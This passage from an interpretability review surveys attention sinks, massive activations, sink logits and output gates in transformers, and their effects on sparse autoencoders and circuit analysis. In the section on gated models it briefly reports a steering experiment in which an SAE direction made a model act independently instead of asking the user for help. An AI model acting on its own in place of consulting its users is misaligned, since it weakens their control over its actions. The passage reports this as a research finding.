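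In Qwen3-8B, SAEs explained 77% of the variance with either kind of score. But classifiers limited to the single best feature averaged 66.7% accuracy on eight tasks with standard SAEs and 81.3% with a version that learns a separate exponent for each feature. Most of the standard SAE's features had no counterpart in the new version, and 86% of those unmatched features' activations occurred at the quarter of tokens with the longest vectors.

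The benefit wasn't universal. The standard SAE was better at detecting sentiment, and the gain in Gemma-2-2B was only 3.4 points. In three models with an older type of normalization, the benefit disappeared in the deep layers. A language model judged about 20% of features interpretable with either score.

These gains are much larger than those from bypass. Even when Delisle and Tan allowed only one feature, bypass changed average probing accuracy by between −2.6 and +1.8 points. Part of the difference may come from the type of SAE. Naihin and Stambler mostly used BatchTopK, which selects the largest activations across a whole batch of tokens, so a few very long vectors can leave fewer features for the other tokens. When they selected features separately for each token, as in the bypass experiments, their gain fell to between 5 and 7 points.

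It is unclear how much of the gain has to do with sinks. Naihin and Stambler write about token length, and the longest quarter of their tokens includes many more than the few with massive activations. A sink-free model would still have tokens of different lengths, so it might also benefit from the new score. But if a few extreme tokens cause most of the damage, filtering them out before training could produce a similar gain.

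### How developers of public SAEs handle outliers

Many developers already correct for outliers, and the simplest method is to drop the first token. Delisle and Tan found that this reduced PC1's share from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B and to 4% in GPT-2. But PC1's share was still 92% in Pythia-1.4B and 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B, which also have massive activations at other positions. In Llama, the method worked only when the text began with the usual start marker, and without it PC1's share was still 91%.

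Another method is to normalize each token's activation to the same length. OpenAI did this for its GPT-2 SAEs. Content error is 1.03 times the total error when measured on normalized activations, compared with 10.9 times for the same SAE on the original ones. But normalizing raised content error from 32% to 47% in SAEs that Delisle and Tan trained on Qwen-2.5-7B.

Some developers instead divide all activations by the same number. *Do LLMs Know Their Vulnerable Scenarios?* (2026) describes this step, and *Qwen3.8-27B-Scope (code-domain SAE suite)* uses a similar one. This scaling makes training easier to tune and scores easier to compare, but it can't change PC1's share because it affects every direction equally.

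Filtering removes tokens with extremely long vectors from the training data. The Qwen team did this for *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a public collection of SAEs for seven Qwen models. Delisle and Tan tested the SAEs for Qwen3-8B with several cutoffs of their own because the team had not published its cutoff. At early and middle layers, removing about 0.8% of tokens reduced the ratio of content error to total error from 92–220 to about 1.03.

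However, an SAE trained this way fails on the tokens excluded from its training. On unfiltered text, the total error of the layer-7 SAEs was above 100%, which is worse than always predicting the average activation. A developer who uses such an SAE in a monitor must therefore skip the same tokens during deployment. Skipping them probably loses little information about the text, but the developer has to keep the skipping rule correct when the start marker or input format changes.

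### SAEs on models with gates or sink logits

If sink-free designs help SAEs, developers should have less need for such corrections on sink-free models. *Qwen-Scope* offers some indirect evidence. It covers older Qwen3 models, which have no attention gates, and newer Qwen3.5 models, which do. It uses the same training pipeline, including a norm filter, for all of them, and reports that extreme activations appeared most often in Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B, both ungated, especially at the first token.

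That fits the expectation, but *Qwen-Scope* doesn't attribute the difference to gates. The larger Qwen3-30B-A3B also has no gates, but the paper doesn't list it among the models with the most outliers. Qwen3.5 also differs in that three quarters of its layers use a recurrent mechanism instead of standard attention.

In *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, Yap (2026) trained nine SAEs on Qwen3.5-35B-A3B with a recipe that neither filters by norm nor removes first tokens. Steering with a direction from one of these SAEs made the model act independently far more often instead of asking the user for help. So SAEs on a gated model can be useful without filtering. However, Yap still had to lower the learning rate in layers with larger activations, and successful steering doesn't show how much of the variance PC1 explained.

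Researchers could test this more directly, without training anything, by comparing PC1's share and content error in Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B. The *Qwen-Scope* SAEs for these models have the same number of features and were trained similarly. The models differ in too many ways for this comparison to isolate the gate's effect, but it would show whether SAEs on a current gated model still need the correction.

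The evidence from gpt-oss-20b, which has sink logits, is less favourable. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) trained SAEs on six models and found that typical activations in gpt-oss-20b were about 34 times as large as in the model with the smallest ones. The gpt-oss-20b SAEs needed a sparsity penalty weight of 300 or 700, compared with 3 for a Gemma model. Part of this difference is due to the scale of the activations. If all activations grow by a factor of 34, the squared error grows by 34² but the penalty only by 34, so the penalty's weight must also rise 34-fold to keep the balance. Dividing the activations by a constant would remove this part of the difference.

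The average size isn't enough to tell whether a few massive activations, outlier features or a generally larger residual stream are responsible. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that sinks on the first token persist in gpt-oss-20b and alternate in strength from layer to layer. They suggest the strength alternates because half of the model's layers can attend only to nearby tokens, so they often can't reach the first one.

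## What remains in large models and what removal costs

Sink logits and gates remove most of the attention on the first token in models with a few hundred million parameters. Developers train larger models on far more text and rarely train a second copy without them, so the evidence at that scale comes mostly from inspecting released models.

### Sink logits in gpt-oss and at MiniMax

Wang measured attention in OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b on eight 1,024-token passages of Wikipedia text. The first token received 0.3% of the attention in the twelve layers limited to nearby tokens. But in six of the twelve layers that can attend to the whole text, it received 9% to 17%, compared with about 0.7% if every position had spread its attention evenly.

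Wang doesn't count this as a sink, although Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues described first-token attention in this model as one. In those six layers, the first token's value vector was 1.1 to 2.9 times the typical length, and Wang concludes that the heads read the token for its content. But a broadcast sink would produce the same measurements, and it seems unlikely that the first token of an arbitrary passage is relevant to so many later positions. Replacing its value vector with one from another passage, as Fesser and colleagues did with images, could help distinguish the two explanations.

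The widely used Hugging Face code drops the phantom's column from these attention maps after the softmax, so the returned weights sum to less than one. The missing part is the weight assigned to the phantom.

Massive activations remain in gpt-oss-20b too. *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models* (Chen, Tian and colleagues, 2026) recorded the largest activations in 24 open models on the same 5,000 texts. In gpt-oss-20b, a value in the residual stream reached 43,008, about 7,000 times the median at the same token. Only three of the 24 models, all of them Gemma models, had larger values. A sink logit more than halved the largest activation in the short runs by Zuhri and colleagues. It may have had a similar effect in gpt-oss-20b, but there is no version without a sink logit to compare it with.

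Short experiments may also understate how large activations become. In one model family in the survey, the largest activation was 7,648 after 5 trillion training tokens and 10,240 after 20 trillion.

The Chinese developer MiniMax tested a sink logit and decided against it. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (Lai, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a design that applies softmax to at most 2,048 tokens at a time. A small extra component selects these tokens in blocks of 128, and it learned to select the first block without being forced to. In the two layers for which the paper shows measurements, every sampled head gave the first token a substantial share of its attention.

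Lai and colleagues then added a sink logit like OpenAI's to a pilot model with 10 billion parameters. In some heads, the sink logit absorbed most of the sink's attention. In others it received little, and the first token remained the main sink. Perplexity on agent tasks did not improve consistently, so the team left the sink logit out of the final design. They report results for individual heads but no average, so the total reduction in sink mass is unclear.

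There are at least two possible reasons why some heads kept their sinks. A phantom and an ordinary sink may work about equally well for letting a head do nothing, so training could settle on either. Some of the remaining sinks may also have been broadcasting, which a phantom can't do because its value vector is zero.

### Gates in large models

The evidence for gates is stronger, because the Qwen researchers compared matched models with 15 billion parameters, and the gate removed about nine tenths of the attention on the first token. But measuring only the first token could miss a sink that has moved elsewhere. Kim and colleagues also trained gated and ungated models with 410 million parameters on texts with a separator token between documents, which could serve as a sink instead. Some token always receives the most attention, so the gated model still had a strongest sink, but it received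 much less attention than the strongest sink in the ungated model.

Among released models, the Qwen family comes closest to a before-and-after comparison, because Qwen3.5 has output gates and Qwen3 doesn't. The table uses figures from Chen and colleagues. "Hybrid" means that most layers use linear attention, which keeps a fixed-size summary of earlier tokens instead of attending to each one.

| Model | Attention | Mixture of experts | Largest activation |
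|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Standard | No | 17,664 |
| Qwen3-32B | Standard | No | 35,328 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Standard | Yes | 1,512 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Gated, hybrid | No | 956 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Gated, hybrid | No | About 1,850 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Gated, hybrid | Yes | 132 |
| gpt-oss-20b | Sink logit | Yes | At least 43,008 |

The largest activations in Qwen3.5 models are 11 to 19 times smaller than those in Qwen3 models of similar size. Three of the four Qwen3.5 models in the survey have no activations that meet the 2024 definition of a massive activation.

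The difference in peaks between Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 can't be attributed to the gate alone, because Qwen3.5 was also trained differently and uses linear attention in most of its layers. The ungated Qwen3-30B-A3B has a smaller peak than the gated Qwen3.5-27B, so other design choices can matter as much. Mixture of experts may be one of them, since the mixture-of-experts model had a peak 14 to 23 times lower in the two Qwen pairs that the researchers compared. But gpt-oss-20b is also a mixture of experts, and its peak is among the highest. Chen and colleagues make no claim about causes.

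### Massive activations in hybrid models

In a hybrid model, massive activations depend on where the softmax layers are. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (Su, Sun and colleagues, 2026) found that these activations peak just before each softmax layer. They fall again soon afterwards if softmax layers are rare, but stay high between softmax layers if those layers are frequent, approaching the pattern of a standard transformer.

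In a model with 1.3 billion parameters, one such peak arose when layer 11 wrote a very large value at one token. The softmax attention in layer 12 used that token as a sink, and the same layer then mostly cancelled the value. In a standard model, this sequence spans most of the layers.

To test the effect of gates, Su and colleagues trained hybrids with up to 1.3 billion parameters from scratch and changed only the gating. Adding an output gate to the softmax layers made the peaks much smaller, but a small peak remained and became more visible as training went on. Removing the linear layers' usual gates increased the peaks only moderately, even though this changed many more layers.

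The same layer-by-layer pattern appeared in all 12 released hybrids the researchers examined, which range from 1.2 to 397 billion parameters and include gated Qwen3.5 models. They tracked whichever token received the most attention in each text, so their method always finds a sink, even if that sink is weak.

They also tested whether the peaks matter, using six released hybrids without gates on their softmax layers. At the input to each softmax layer, they set the first token's four largest values to zero. Average accuracy on ten tasks fell from 51.6% to 29.4%. It fell most on tasks that require finding something in the text. On the hardest search task, accuracy fell from 36.9% to 4.3%, whereas on questions about everyday physical knowledge it fell only from 70.1% to 66.8%. In the two models where they also tried setting four random values to zero, retrieval stayed close to normal.

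The opposite intervention, keeping the large values from fading between softmax layers, slightly raised average accuracy on four retrieval tasks, from 35.3% to 37.1%, without any retraining. Both results support the view that massive activations are useful in models without gates, but they don't show whether a gated model depends on its smaller peaks in the same way.

### A small study in which gating did little

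*Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* reports the least favourable result for gates. Its models have about one million parameters and, despite the title, its longest texts have 768 tokens. The models had to find a value hidden among filler symbols. Sink mass averaged 0.316 in three ungated models and 0.261 in three gated ones. But it ranged from 0.089 to 0.455 among the ungated models, so the researchers call the comparison inconclusive.

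Their explanation is that the gates had not learned to close. The gates' average value was 0.686, compared with 0.116 in the large Qwen model. The Qwen ablation supports this explanation, because a gate that couldn't fall below 0.5 left nearly all of the sink in place. The small models were also trained on only about 2.3 million tokens. In the larger models of Zuhri and colleagues, 10,000 training steps were enough for a gate to remove nearly all sinks. The study is therefore weak evidence about whether gates work in large models.

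In another experiment from the same paper, the researchers kept standard attention but trained the model to predict only the final answer instead of every token. Sink mass fell from 31.6% to 4.9%, while accuracy stayed about the same. This fits the no-op account, since a head that doesn't have to produce useful output at every position has less need for a sink.

The researchers also lengthened the texts from 96 to 768 tokens. Sink mass in the standard model fell from 31.6% to 12.6%, but the sink grew from about 30 times to 97 times the share it would get if attention were spread evenly. Sink mass alone is therefore a poor way to compare texts of different lengths, since 5% can be unremarkable in a very short text and a strong concentration in a long one.

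### Effects on capability

Sink logits and gates don't seem to make models worse, and often make them slightly better. Wang trained three models of each type at each size. The table shows the average loss of the standard models and how much each variant lowered it.

| Parameters | Standard loss | Reduction with sink logit | Reduction with sink logit and value gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 4.212 | 0.019 | 0.022 |
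| 50 million | 3.540 | 0.007 | 0.013 |
| 124 million | 3.371 | 0.005 | 0.011 |
| 350 million | 3.029 | 0.010 | 0.019 |

These gains are small. At 350 million parameters, adding a sink logit lowered the loss by 0.001, 0.027 and 0.003 in the three runs, so most of the average gain comes from one run. At 124 million parameters, the differences in accuracy on standard benchmarks were no larger than the variation between runs.

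A gate on the output adds many more weights than a sink logit does, so a better result could be due to the larger model. The 410-million-parameter comparison by Kim and colleagues rules this out. Their gate added 1,024 × 1,024 weights to each layer, and they removed the same number by narrowing the feed-forward block from 4,096 to 3,584 units. After both models trained on 15 billion tokens, perplexity was 27.99 with the gate and 29.53 without it.

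Gates also improved predictions in the Qwen study and in the 2-billion-parameter models of Qiu and colleagues. Predictions improved in all three studies, but the size of the improvement depends on the training set-up.

The largest reported benefit is on long texts. After the Qwen researchers extended their models' context windows to 128,000 tokens, the gated model scored almost twice as high as the ungated one on RULER, a benchmark that tests whether a model can find and combine information in long inputs.

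A model with sinks can still do well at 128,000 tokens. MiniMax's sparse model has sinks, and it scored 72.1 on RULER at that length after about 140 billion tokens of training on long texts. Its counterpart with full attention scored 72.0. These scores aren't comparable with Qwen's because the models differ, but they suggest that a gate may help more when a developer extends a model beyond the lengths it was trained on than when the developer trains it extensively on long texts.

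Variants that replace softmax carry more risk. Softpick removes sinks most completely, but its results at scale are the least encouraging so far. It roughly matched softmax at 340 million parameters and did worse at 1.8 billion. Zuhri and colleagues suspect that dead heads and weak retrieval are responsible. If so, the problem could get worse in larger models and longer texts.

Sigmoid attention needs a negative offset to limit its total weight, and the right offset depends on the length of the text. Subtracting log n from each score gives n tokens with a score of 0 a total weight of about 1. If the offset stays at about −8.3, the value for 4,096 tokens, a million such tokens receive a total weight of about 250, which could make the head's output far too large. A developer who extends the context therefore has to adjust the offset or train the model to compensate, whereas softmax rescales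 its weights automatically.

### Parameters, kernels and speed

The number of added parameters is rarely an obstacle. A sink logit and a value gate together add only about 25,000 parameters to Wang's largest model, and the full output gate makes the 15-billion-parameter Qwen model about 1.3% larger.

Software support matters more. Most developers compute attention with fused kernels, which are GPU programs that do all the steps together without storing the full table of weights. An output gate acts after the kernel finishes, so the kernel can stay the same. A sink logit changes the softmax denominator, so the kernel must either support it directly or receive a modified input.

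Wang took the second route and added the phantom to the input as an extra token. To give it the right score, he lengthened every query and key by one number. The extra number is √d in each query, b in the phantom's key and 0 in every other key. After the usual division by √d, the phantom's score is b and the other scores are unchanged. Fused kernels require vector lengths divisible by eight, so a vector of 64 numbers grows to 72, and computing the scores takes about an eighth more computation.

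Training one 350-million-parameter model took Wang between 29 and 47 hours on a single consumer graphics card, depending on the variant and the kernel. He doesn't separate the effects of variant and kernel, but the range suggests that an unusual attention design can be slow to train until someone writes an efficient kernel for it.

Sinks make the workload uneven across processors in sparse attention. At MiniMax, nearly every position selected the block that contains the first token, so the processor handling that block received far more work than the others. Lai and colleagues wrote a scheduler that splits the work on heavily used blocks into smaller pieces. Removing the sink would make this imbalance less common, but it can occur with any block that many positions select.

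### Adding a variant to a trained model

Developers can't make an existing model sink-free by deleting its massive activations. Sun, Chen and colleagues found that deleting them destroyed Llama 2 7B's predictions, and Su and colleagues found that it severely damaged hybrid models. Developers would instead have to add a new component and continue training.

Adding a sink logit or a gate to a trained model can do almost no harm at first. A sink logit with a very negative b leaves the attention weights almost unchanged, and a gate can start almost fully open. Wang starts his value gates at sigmoid(4), about 0.98. But further training may then create little pressure to remove a sink that already works. In MiniMax's pilot, some heads kept their sinks even though a sink logit was available, so it is doubtful that adding one later would remove more.

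MiniMax's conversion of a trained model from full to sparse attention gives a rough idea of how much more training a model might need to remove its sinks. The original model had trained on 2.6 trillion tokens, and the conversion took another 400 billion, or about 15% as many. Adding a gate changes the computation less than switching to sparse attention and might need less training. For vision transformers, Jiang and colleagues' test-time registers require no retraining, but they move the sink to a new token instead of removing it.

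### Which deployed models use them

By late 2026, several major families of open-weight models use a sink-free variant, and at least one developer has rejected one:

| Model family | Design | Described by |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss (OpenAI) | Learned sink logit in every head | OpenAI's model card |
| Qwen3.5 (Alibaba) | Output gate in every fourth layer, linear attention in the others | Su and colleagues |
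| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | Output gate in 24 of 93 layers, linear attention in the others | *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* |
| MiniMax-M3 (MiniMax) | Sparse softmax attention without a sink logit | Lai and colleagues |

Developers may have made these choices without considering interpretability. Gates and sink logits can improve a model's predictions, and hybrid designs use much less memory. The study in the table estimates that Kimi K3 needs about 24 gigabytes to store the information attention uses for a million tokens, while a model of the same depth with standard attention in every layer would need about 2,600 gigabytes. The estimate assumes values for two dimensions that the developer has not published.

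No two released models in any of these families differ only in their attention design. However, the Qwen researchers have published a smaller matched pair from their gating study, two one-billion-parameter models, one with an output gate and one without. Kim and colleagues used this pair to study gradients, and other researchers could use it to compare circuits, SAEs or probes without training a language model themselves.

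## Whether circuits become clearer

In a standard model, most of the weight on an attention map goes to tokens that tell a researcher little about the circuit. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, measured where the last token of a short prompt sends its attention in six models of about 7 billion parameters. Averaged over all layers and heads, 64% to 80% of that attention went to the first token and the last token itself. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) found that heads attending mainly to the first token are widespread in models with 100 million parameters or more, but never occur in the first two layers. This fits how sinks usually form, because an early feed-forward block must first produce the massive activation.

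A bright first column in an attention map can mislead, but when the sink is a no-op, the column also shows where the head is inactive. If a head attends to something other than the sink only after an apostrophe, as one head in Gemma 7B does, that pattern is a good clue to its function.

In a gated model, an idle head may appear to attend to ordinary tokens while its gate suppresses the head's output. Someone who looks only at the attention map could mistake it for a working head. A sink logit avoids this problem because the weights on real tokens become small when the head is idle.

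### Correcting the map

*Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020) proposed a correction three years before Xiao and colleagues named attention sinks. Instead of the weight aᵢⱼ alone, the researcher plots the length of what the head actually adds from token j:

‖aᵢⱼ W_O vⱼ‖

where W_O is the matrix that turns the head's output into a residual stream vector. *Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory* (2021) illustrates why this matters. A weight of 0.1 on a value vector of length 20 contributes twice as much as a weight of 1 on a vector of length 1.

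Suppose a head gives 80% of its attention to a sink and 15% to a name it is copying. For simplicity, assume W_O doesn't change vector lengths.

| Token | Attention weight | Length of value vector | Product | Share of the products |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First token (sink) | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 9% |
| Name | 0.15 | 2 | 0.30 | 68% |
| All other tokens | 0.05 | 2 | 0.10 | 23% |

The corrected map highlights the name, and the correction doesn't change the model. The correction helps less when the sink's value vector is longer. In Wang's standard 124-million-parameter model, where that vector was 0.42 times the usual length, it would reduce the first token's share only from 6.0% to about 2.6%.

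Researchers should plot the products themselves as well as each token's share of the total. In the earlier example of the idle name-copying head, the start marker still accounts for 63% of the total after the correction, but the products add up to only 0.035. This total is about a fiftieth of the length of an ordinary value vector, which is small enough to show that the head is idle.

A broadcast sink rightly stays bright on the corrected map because the head does add the sink's vector. The correction can't show whether contributions from different tokens cancel, or whether the model uses what the head adds. Researchers still need interventions for that.

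### Sparse attention post-training

The closest experiment on whether cleaner attention leads to simpler circuits comes from Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*. They took two trained models, GPT-2 with 124 million parameters and OLMo with 7 billion, and added a switch to every connection between two tokens in every head. The switch is on with probability sigmoid(qᵢ·kⱼ), and the ordinary softmax weight is multiplied by 1 if it is on and by 0 if it is off. Further training then minimized the expected number of open connections while holding the loss near a target:

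minimize Σ sigmoid(qᵢ·kⱼ), subject to loss ≤ τ

The penalty grows automatically while the loss is below the target τ and shrinks when the loss exceeds it. The researchers set the targets just above the original losses, at 3.50 versus 3.48 for GPT-2 and 2.29 versus 2.25 for OLMo. GPT-2 kept 0.22% of its connections and OLMo kept 0.44%.

The researchers used activation patching to find circuits. They ran each model on a prompt and on a corrupted version with a different answer. Then they replaced one component's activation in the original run with its activation from the corrupted run and measured how much the model's preference for the right answer changed. They ranked the components by this effect and counted how many they had to keep to preserve 90% of the preference.

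On a task that involves copying a string of letters, the original GPT-2 needed 61 heads and the sparse one needed 9. The sparse model's heads also had cleaner attention maps, in which each token attended to a single earlier position at a fixed distance. Induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it, show this pattern. Across all tasks and both models, the sparse circuits had 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5 to 97 times fewer connections.

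In one exception, the sparse GPT-2 needed more heads than the original to complete a range of years with a later year when the researchers ranked heads by their average importance over many prompts. They suspect the sparse model uses different circuits for different prompts. A model can therefore have a simpler circuit for each prompt and still be harder to describe across the whole task.

Sparse attention also simplified attribution graphs, which show how features in one part of a model influence features in another. For the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", five heads in the sparse GPT-2 carried 80% of the influence from features for "large" to the answer "small", compared with more than forty in the original model.

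The sink also largely disappeared, with attention to the first token close to zero from layer 5 of GPT-2 onwards. But the loss of the sink can't explain most of the removal of connections. In the 64-token texts used for GPT-2, the causal mask allows 2,080 connections per head, and only 64 of them lead to the first token. Deleting all 64 would remove about 3% of the connections, whereas the post-training removed 99.8%.

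Nearly all the deleted connections were therefore between ordinary tokens, and their removal may be what made the circuits smaller. The sparse models also had extra training that the originals didn't. Penalizing only connections to the first token would separate the effect of removing the sink from the effect of removing other connections. The heads could still close their switches to add nothing, so they wouldn't need a new sink elsewhere.

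### What a gate does to the standard analysis

Output gates make one common method of circuit analysis harder. Let xⱼ be the normalized residual stream at position j, and W_V the matrix that turns it into a value vector. A standard head adds

oᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ W_O W_V xⱼ

to the residual stream at position i. Once the attention weights are fixed, the head applies the same linear map, W_O W_V, to every token it reads. A researcher can compute this product once and study what the head copies without running any text through the model.

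With an elementwise gate gᵢ, the head adds

oᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ W_O diag(gᵢ) W_V xⱼ

where diag(gᵢ) is a matrix with the gate's values on its diagonal. The gate depends on the current token, so the linear map now changes from position to position. Suppose W_O turns a value vector (v₁, v₂) into (v₁ + v₂, v₁ − v₂), and the head reads the vector (1, 2). With the gate fully open, it writes (3, −1). With a gate of (1, 0) it writes (1, 1), and with a gate of (0, 1) it writes (2, −2). The same head can thus write in three different directions after reading the same token.

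Attribution graphs treat the influence of one feature on another as linear. To make this possible, researchers freeze the attention weights and the normalization at the values they take on one text. In a gated model they must freeze the gate as well. The graph is then valid for that text, but it doesn't explain why the gate was open. For that, the researcher has to divide a small change in the head's output into three parts:

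δoᵢ ≈ Σⱼ δaᵢⱼ W_O diag(gᵢ) vⱼ + Σⱼ aᵢⱼ W_O diag(gᵢ) δvⱼ + W_O diag(δgᵢ) Σⱼ aᵢⱼ vⱼ

The terms describe changes in where the head attends, what it reads there, and what the gate lets through. A standard head has only the first two. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) addresses the first term with a method that explains attention patterns through interactions between features. The gate should be easier to explain than an attention pattern because each gate value, before the sigmoid, is a weighted sum over the current token's features, whereas an attention score depends on pairs of features at two positions.

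An elementwise gate may make heads easier to interpret in one respect. In a standard head, a researcher can rotate the coordinates of the value vectors and undo the rotation in W_O without changing the model's output, so a single coordinate has no meaning of its own. The gate removes this freedom because it acts on each coordinate separately. Training could then give individual coordinates distinct roles, but this is a hypothesis based on the mathematics and not a measured result.

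A sink logit has a much milder effect because it multiplies the head's whole output by a single number, so the map becomes cᵢ W_O W_V. In the example, a factor of 0.12 gives (0.36, −0.12), which points in the same direction as (3, −1). The attention weights on real tokens already include this factor, so freezing those weights also freezes the factor.

A gate with one number per head falls between the two, because it preserves the direction of the head's output but adds trained weights that need explaining. In the Qwen ablation, it removed almost as much of the sink as the elementwise gate did, so a developer who wanted simpler circuit analysis would lose little sink reduction by choosing it.

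### A sink logit inside a circuit

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, describe a circuit in which a sink logit has a clear function. At OpenAI, they trained small models on Python code with most weights set to zero, in the sparsest models all but about one in a thousand. One task was to decide whether a list needs one closing bracket or two:

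1. The embedding of an opening bracket writes to a few dimensions of the residual stream, which mark the token as a bracket.
2. A head in layer 2 attends almost evenly to the whole text, so its output is the average of these marks. This average represents how deeply the list is nested.
3. A head in layer 4 uses the average as its query. In a flat list, its scores stay well below the sink logit and it writes almost nothing. In a nested list, they rise well above it, and the head promotes the double bracket.

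The sink logit is therefore the threshold that turns a gradual measure of depth into a yes-or-no decision. This explanation also led to the correct prediction that the model would fail on long nested lists, since the first head averages over the text and a long list should dilute the signal. Ordinary dense models of similar ability failed in the same way.

The researchers also report that a sink logit "leads to cleaner attention circuits" in their models without affecting the loss much. This direct comparison of circuits favours a sink-free variant, but it consists of one sentence and one plot in an appendix, and models with such sparse weights may not be representative. Most of the clarity in these models comes from the sparse weights, which made circuits about 16 times smaller than in a dense model with the same loss. Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models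 of similar ability.

### Using a sink to switch heads off

Researchers can also use sinks to find circuits. Zhou and colleagues wanted to know why models often complete "An animal that is not an amphibian is a" with "frog". In chosen layers, they allowed a token to attend only to the first token and itself. Heads in those layers could no longer bring in information from other positions, while the feed-forward blocks ran as usual.

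The table shows each model's accuracy on prompts with a negation and how many percentage points two interventions added. In the "sinking" column, the restriction applies from some middle or late layer to the end of the model. The last column shows the gain from skipping the later layers entirely.

| Model | Accuracy of full model | Gain from sinking later attention | Gain from skipping later layers |
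|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 45.2% | 20.7 | 16.4 |
| Llama 3.1 | 50.5% | 17.3 | 3.1 |
| Gemma 2 | 49.7% | 16.4 | 10.0 |
| OLMo 2 | 54.0% | 14.7 | 7.6 |
| Qwen3 | 55.7% | 8.5 | 3.9 |
| Qwen2.5 | 57.6% | 7.8 | 1.8 |

Accuracy rose in every model, so some later heads must have been promoting the wrong answer. The gains may be slightly inflated because the researchers chose the best starting layer for each model using the same prompts. They also restricted a few layers at a time in Llama 3.1 8B and found that attention around layer 14 is necessary for handling negation, while attention around layer 17 works against it.

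Zhou and colleagues point out that the method is equivalent to blocking attention to all other tokens. They prefer to think of it as directing heads' attention to the sink, where it usually goes by default, which should disturb the model less than an intervention that never occurs in training.

In a sink-free model, a head may no longer be able to idle by attending to the first token. That token's value vector had an ordinary length in Wang's model with a sink logit, so forcing a head to attend to it would make the head write the token's content. A researcher could instead set the head's output to zero by closing the gate or moving all the weight to the phantom, which is close to what the model does when the head is idle. This is simpler than forcing attention onto the first token and seems to be a modest advantage of these designs.

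### Do some architectures have more compact circuits?

Venkatesh (2026) argues in *Architecture, Not Scale* that the type of attention affects circuits more than model size does. The study compares three Qwen2.5 models with three Pythia models. The Qwen2.5 models use grouped-query attention, in which several query heads share one set of keys and values to save memory. In the Pythia models, every head has its own. The table shows how many heads Venkatesh had to remove to cause 80% of the possible damage on each task.

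| Task | Pythia | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Completing a sentence with the right name | 2 to 5 | 1 |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | 22 and 28 in the two larger models | 2 to 6 |
| Recalling facts known to all models in the family | 50 to 135 | 1 |

The difference is large, but counting removals favours Qwen2.5, because removing one shared value head in the 7-billion-parameter model affects seven query heads. Its six removals on the sequence task may therefore affect up to 42 query heads, more than the 28 needed in the largest Pythia model.

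In the two larger Qwen2.5 models, the most important head for names and facts is also in the first layer. Removing it may damage the processing of any text, not just a circuit for a particular task. Venkatesh's control doesn't rule this out, because it removed a random head from a middle layer. The models also differ in training data, tokenizer and training recipe, and Venkatesh agrees that only matched models could isolate the effect of grouped-query attention.

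Circuit analysis has also worked on a model family with gates. In *Who Asks, Who Answers*, Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026) studied Qwen3.5 and IBM's Granite 4.0, both hybrids of linear and softmax attention. They gave the models a dictionary of eight word pairs and asked for the value of one key. In Qwen3.5-9B, one softmax layer looks up the answer, and the three linear-attention layers just before it determine which entry it looks up. When the researchers replaced the output of these three layers with their output from a prompt about another key, the model gave that key's value in 99% of cases.

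Removing the three layers' attention output reduced the softmax layer's attention to the correct entry from 83% to 6%. The model still answered every question correctly because later softmax layers found the entry on their own.

When the attention output of the first three layers was removed instead, accuracy fell to about zero and perplexity on ordinary text rose from 10.6 to 1,059. This supports the suspicion that damaging the first layer in Venkatesh's study harmed the model's performance in general.

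Zeng and colleagues replaced the output of whole groups of layers, a method that works whether or not the heads are gated. They don't analyse sinks or output gates, so their study shows that researchers can find circuits in a gated model, but not that gates made the search easier.

### What would remain difficult without sinks

Much of the difficulty in understanding attention seems to have causes other than sinks. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic describe preliminary experiments on an 18-layer model, in which they trained a replacement for an attention layer that lets each feature combine the attention patterns of several heads. When they restricted each feature to one head, the replacement usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same error. An SAE trained on the value vectors of two layers together needed about half as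 many active features as two separate SAEs.

A model therefore seems to spread an attention task over several heads and layers, so the map of any one head shows only part of it. Removing sinks would make each map easier to read, but there is no obvious reason it would gather the task into one head.

Jermyn and colleagues consider explaining why a model attends where it does the main open problem. They tried to explain attention patterns by pairing features of the query with features of the key. The simplest version couldn't reproduce the patterns accurately with a reasonably small number of features, and nearly all of its accuracy came from about a thousand induction features.

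### The missing comparison

No one appears to have published a circuit study of matched gated and ungated models, but the Qwen team's pair of one-billion-parameter models would make one possible. Researchers could use activation patching on familiar tasks, such as completing a sentence with the right name, to measure how much each head matters. They could then test how well three kinds of attention map identify the important heads: raw attention, attention weighted by the size of the value vectors, and, in the gated model, the same weighting with the gate included.

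If raw attention maps work better in the gated model, but weighted maps work equally well in both models, correcting the maps would be enough. If the gated model still does better with weighted maps, that would be evidence for designing sinks out. The researchers should also count gates as parts of a circuit. Otherwise the gated model could appear simpler only because some of its computation had moved into the gates.

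Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) used controls in *Sparse Transformer* that a study of sink-free attention could copy. They trained 35 small models on the same data in the same order, varying the width of the feed-forward blocks and how many neurons could be active at once. Another language model described what activates each neuron, then used the description to predict the neuron's activity. The predictions were right 87% of the time for a sparse model, 61% for a dense model with the same loss and 67% for a dense model of the same width. Neither lower loss nor a wider feed-forward block therefore explains the sparse model's higher score.

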